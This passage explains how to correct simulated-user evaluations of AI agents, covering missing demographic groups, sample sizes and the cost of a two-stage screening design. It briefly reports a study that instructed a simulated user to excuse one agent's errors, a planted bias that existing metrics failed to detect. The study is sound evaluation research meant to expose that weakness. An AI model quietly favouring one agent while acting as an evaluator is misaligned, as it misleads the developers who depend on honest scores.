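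The correction also needs tasks that people haven't attempted. In Zhou and colleagues' study, people attempted all 165 tasks, so the simulated runs could add nothing to the estimate for those tasks.

### Groups missing from the human sample

The correction removes the simulator's average error for the people in the sample. It contains no information about anyone else. Suppose the human sample includes only group A, and group B makes up a share $w_B$ of the agent's users. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the differences between the human and simulated success rates for each group. If the developer applies the correction to all users, the estimate is too high by

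$$w_B\,(d_A - d_B) .$$

The results from *Lost in Simulation* show how large the error from an unrepresentative human sample can be. On the study's 18 tasks, the agent succeeded with 50.0% of simulated customers, 50.6% of Standard American English (SAE) speakers and 39.4% of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) speakers. A developer who recruited only SAE speakers would measure a simulator error of just 0.6 points and correct the estimate to 50.6%. If half of the agent's users spoke AAVE, the true rate would be 45.0%, so the corrected estimate would be off by $0.5 \times (50.6 - 39.4) = 5.6$ points, and recruiting more SAE speakers would not reduce this error.

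The developer has to recruit people from each group and calculate a separate correction for each. Reliably detecting an 11-point gap between two groups takes about 300 independent conversations per group. With a correlation of 0.2, the simulated runs would reduce that number by only about 12.

### Simulated screening followed by human tests

Zhou and colleagues recommend a two-stage design in which researchers use simulators to compare many agents, then have people check the results on fewer tasks. They also advise using one set of human conversations to improve a simulator and a different set to evaluate it.

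Prices from earlier studies give a rough idea of the cost. Suppose a developer has ten agents and runs each one three times on all 165 τ-bench tasks. At the 2024 price of $0.61 per retail task, the 4,950 simulated conversations cost about $3,000. If people then hold 495 conversations with each of the two best agents, at about $6 per conversation, that adds about $5,900. Testing all ten agents with people would cost nearly $30,000.

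The saving depends on the simulator not eliminating the best agent. Simulators sometimes rank agents differently than people do, so keeping more than two finalists would be safer when the scores are close. A simulated user may also favor one agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* introduced this bias by telling the simulated user to excuse one agent's errors. The bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the four existing sets of measures the study tested detected it. Using simulators from several companies in the first stage would make such a bias easier to notice.

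If the developer picks the human tasks at random within each domain and level of difficulty, the same conversations can also correct the simulated scores. The human stage becomes much more expensive when the finalists have similar success rates. Distinguishing an agent that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 76% of the time would take around 1,700 conversations per agent and cost about $20,000 in total. Checking a single agent for a gap as large as the one between SAE and AAVE speakers would take about 600 conversations and cost $3,600.
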